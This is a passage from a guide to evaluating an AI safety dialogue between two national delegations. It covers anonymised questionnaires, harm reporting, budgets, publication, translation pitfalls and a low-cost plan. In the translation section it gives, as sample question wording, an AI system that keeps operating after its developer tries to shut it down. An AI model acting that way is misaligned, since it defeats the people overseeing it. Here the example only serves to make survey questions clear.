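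The agreed page should also list the harms that would count against the dialogue whatever else it achieved. Besides threats, lost jobs and leaked answers, these should include disclosing how to build a more dangerous system and revealing a country's AI capabilities against its government's wishes. The list should also include participants going home with a false belief that makes conflict more likely, for example that the other side has secretly abandoned safety testing.

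The prediction test can miss a false belief. If a single loud participant convinces A's delegation that B's researchers all regard safety as a Western trick, the test will reveal the mistake only if it includes a question on that subject. The open question in the interviews gives evaluators a second chance to catch it.

Somebody needs the power to stop the dialogue if harm occurs. The facilitator is a poor choice because stopping would end her own work. One person from each delegation and one from the funder could each have the right to suspend the meetings without telling the others why, since the reason might expose somebody.

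### Who evaluates and who pays

Krasovska and Kyselova list six kinds of people who can evaluate a dialogue, including the project's own manager and a member of the donor's staff, and note that they differ in objectivity. They think a project manager can assess how well the dialogue ran, but that an evaluation expert should assess its results. For an AI safety dialogue, a good team would be a professional evaluator from outside the project and a facilitator who has no stake in the dialogue and ideally comes from a third country.

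A sympathetic competitor can also help evaluate a dialogue, because someone who runs similar dialogues knows which successes are easy to exaggerate. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *2022 HD Roundtable Outcome Statement* (2022) reports that organisations in the peace sector now use "critical peers" to challenge their claims about what they achieved.

The evaluation needs its own budget. The OSCE review found that facilitators and organisers, given the choice, often prefer to spend money on the dialogue. On rough assumptions, the full plan would take about 60 working days: 10 to design the evaluation, 5 for the questionnaires, 20 for two rounds of interviews with all 16 participants, 15 to trace three ideas and 10 to write the report.

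How the funder uses the results also matters. The OSCE review warns that if donors base funding decisions on an organisation's ratings of its own work, it has a reason to emphasise successes and play down failures. A funder can reduce this pressure by promising in advance to pay for the next meeting unless the evaluator finds harm. Organisers can then learn that one of their methods doesn't work without losing funding for that meeting.

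### Protecting the participants

The safest way to keep answers confidential is not to collect names. Krasovska and Kyselova insist on anonymous questionnaires, and the design in the example makes this easier than usual because it compares topics, so the evaluator doesn't need to know who gave which answers. Each questionnaire can show only the delegation. But without names, she can't follow one person's answers over time, and if two people skip the last questionnaire, she can't tell how much their absence changed the averages.

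Group results can also expose people. Suppose B's government insists that its companies would always respect an agreed red line, but the median answer from B's eight delegates is a 20% chance that they would. At least four delegates must have answered 20% or less, so if the list of participants is public, publishing the median would put all eight under suspicion. The evaluator should therefore publish the average error of the predictions across both delegations, and never what either delegation answered. She can destroy the sheets once she has calculated the medians and errors.

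Interview notes are harder to protect, because a distinctive remark can identify someone even without a name. The guide advises evaluators to write down quotations instead of making audio recordings. For participants who could lose their freedom, even written quotations may be too risky, because a security service can search a laptop at the border regardless of any promise of confidentiality. A paraphrase that the participant has approved is safer.

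Interviewers can be at risk as well as participants. KFPE's *Monitoring & Reflection during the research activity*, guidance from a Swiss commission on research partnerships, points out that staff and local partners can face danger for their involvement in research under highly authoritarian governments. An interviewer who lives in B may be easier for B's experts to talk to, but B's authorities can also reach her more easily. If the participants think the risk is serious, the evaluator should skip the follow-up interviews in B and talk to participants at the next meeting abroad.

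#### What to publish

The evaluator can publish the original page of aims, the questions, the average error for each format, a summary of the session logs and any harm she can describe without identifying anyone. Krasovska and Kyselova advise against giving survey results as percentages when a dialogue has 20 participants or fewer. "Two of the 16" is less misleading than "12.5%", which makes a small group sound like a large survey. If a category, such as retired generals, has only one participant, the report should omit that category.

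The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue says that more donors now accept spoken reports, partly to protect confidential mediation. Spoken reports are a sensible way to give the funder sensitive details, but nobody else can check them years later. The contract should therefore require the evaluator to publish the main result, whatever it is. It can let each delegation remove details that endanger someone, but not disappointing results.

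### Asking the same question in two languages

A bad translation can look like a misunderstanding between the delegations. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for "safety" and "security". An American asked about AI safety may think of a model that escapes human control, while her Chinese counterpart thinks of hackers. Their answers will differ, and each will predict the other's badly, even if they agree about both dangers.

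The usual check is to have a second person translate the Chinese version of the questions back into English, but this can miss differences in meaning, since *anquan* translates back to "safety" even if Chinese readers understood it differently. It is better to describe the event instead of using the word "safety", for example "an AI system that keeps operating after its developer has tried to shut it down". The evaluator can also randomly give half of a small group of bilingual experts the English version and the other half the Chinese version, then rewrite any question on which the two halves give clearly different answers.

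If a faulty question remains, it affects both formats about equally at the start. But a facilitated session may clear up confusion over a word, causing errors to drop sharply. This is useful, but the participants have learned more about vocabulary than about each other's views on AI. The session log should record when this happens.

### Does measurement spoil the conversation?

Many facilitators fear that people will speak less freely if they know someone is evaluating them. Mediators have worried about this for years. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2025) recalls that people at its meetings in 2014 and 2015 were already discussing how to find evaluation methods that would help mediation more than they hampered it.

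The fear is justified for recordings and observers, so this plan uses neither. It is less justified for a short questionnaire that participants fill in outside the sessions, since privately writing a number on an unsigned sheet exposes a person less than saying it aloud in front of 15 others. Krasovska and Kyselova suggest telling participants that the evaluation concerns the dialogue, not them or their views. If a delegation still objects, it can collect its own members' unsigned sheets and hand over only the medians. If it refuses that too, the organiser should hold the meeting anyway, because a dialogue can be useful even if it is poorly evaluated.

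Writing down a prediction may also change how people listen. An expert who has just guessed that B's median is 40 will probably be curious whether the guess is right. That could make the whole meeting more productive than one without a questionnaire. The effect would apply to facilitated and chaired topics alike, so the comparison between them would still be fair.

The other common objection is that people start working towards the measure and forget its purpose. A facilitator who knows she needs a 5-point advantage could have each delegation read out its answers. Errors would fall to almost nothing, but nobody would understand why the other side believed what it did. An organiser could also improve the scores by inviting people who know very little about the other country, because they have the most to learn.

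Both tricks are fairly easy to prevent. The facilitator shouldn't see the questions, and the last questionnaire should include some new ones. The organiser should choose the participants before anyone takes the test. Most importantly, nobody's pay should depend on the score, because people are much less tempted to cheat when missing a target only means trying a different method next time.

### A cheaper version

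Some organisers will ask whether the money for evaluation would do more good elsewhere. Interpeace (2006), a peacebuilding organisation, argued that the most productive investment in a dialogue is in its initial planning, not in monitoring and evaluation. That is a good reason not to spend 60 days evaluating a weekend meeting, but not a good reason to skip agreeing on what the dialogue should change, since that is part of the planning.

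Krasovska and Kyselova recommend that every dialogue evaluate its process and first results at the final meeting, and treat the long-term evaluation as an optional project with separate funding. An organiser with little money could do the following:

1. Write the page of aims, including what would count as failure.
2. Assign topics to the two formats at random.
3. Give participants the questionnaire a month before the meeting and again on the last day.
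4. Fill in the session log during a 15-minute debriefing.
5. Call every participant within two weeks to ask about harm.
6. Send the questionnaire once more after six months, and ask what became of one named idea.

This version would take one person about eight working days, and random assignment adds almost nothing to that. The evaluator would lose the repeated baselines and most of the interviews, so she would know much less about why people learned and whether they used what they learned. She would also have to rely on a single participant or official for an account of what happened to the named idea.

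If even this is too much, the organiser should keep the first questionnaire and the calls about harm, because nothing done later can replace them.
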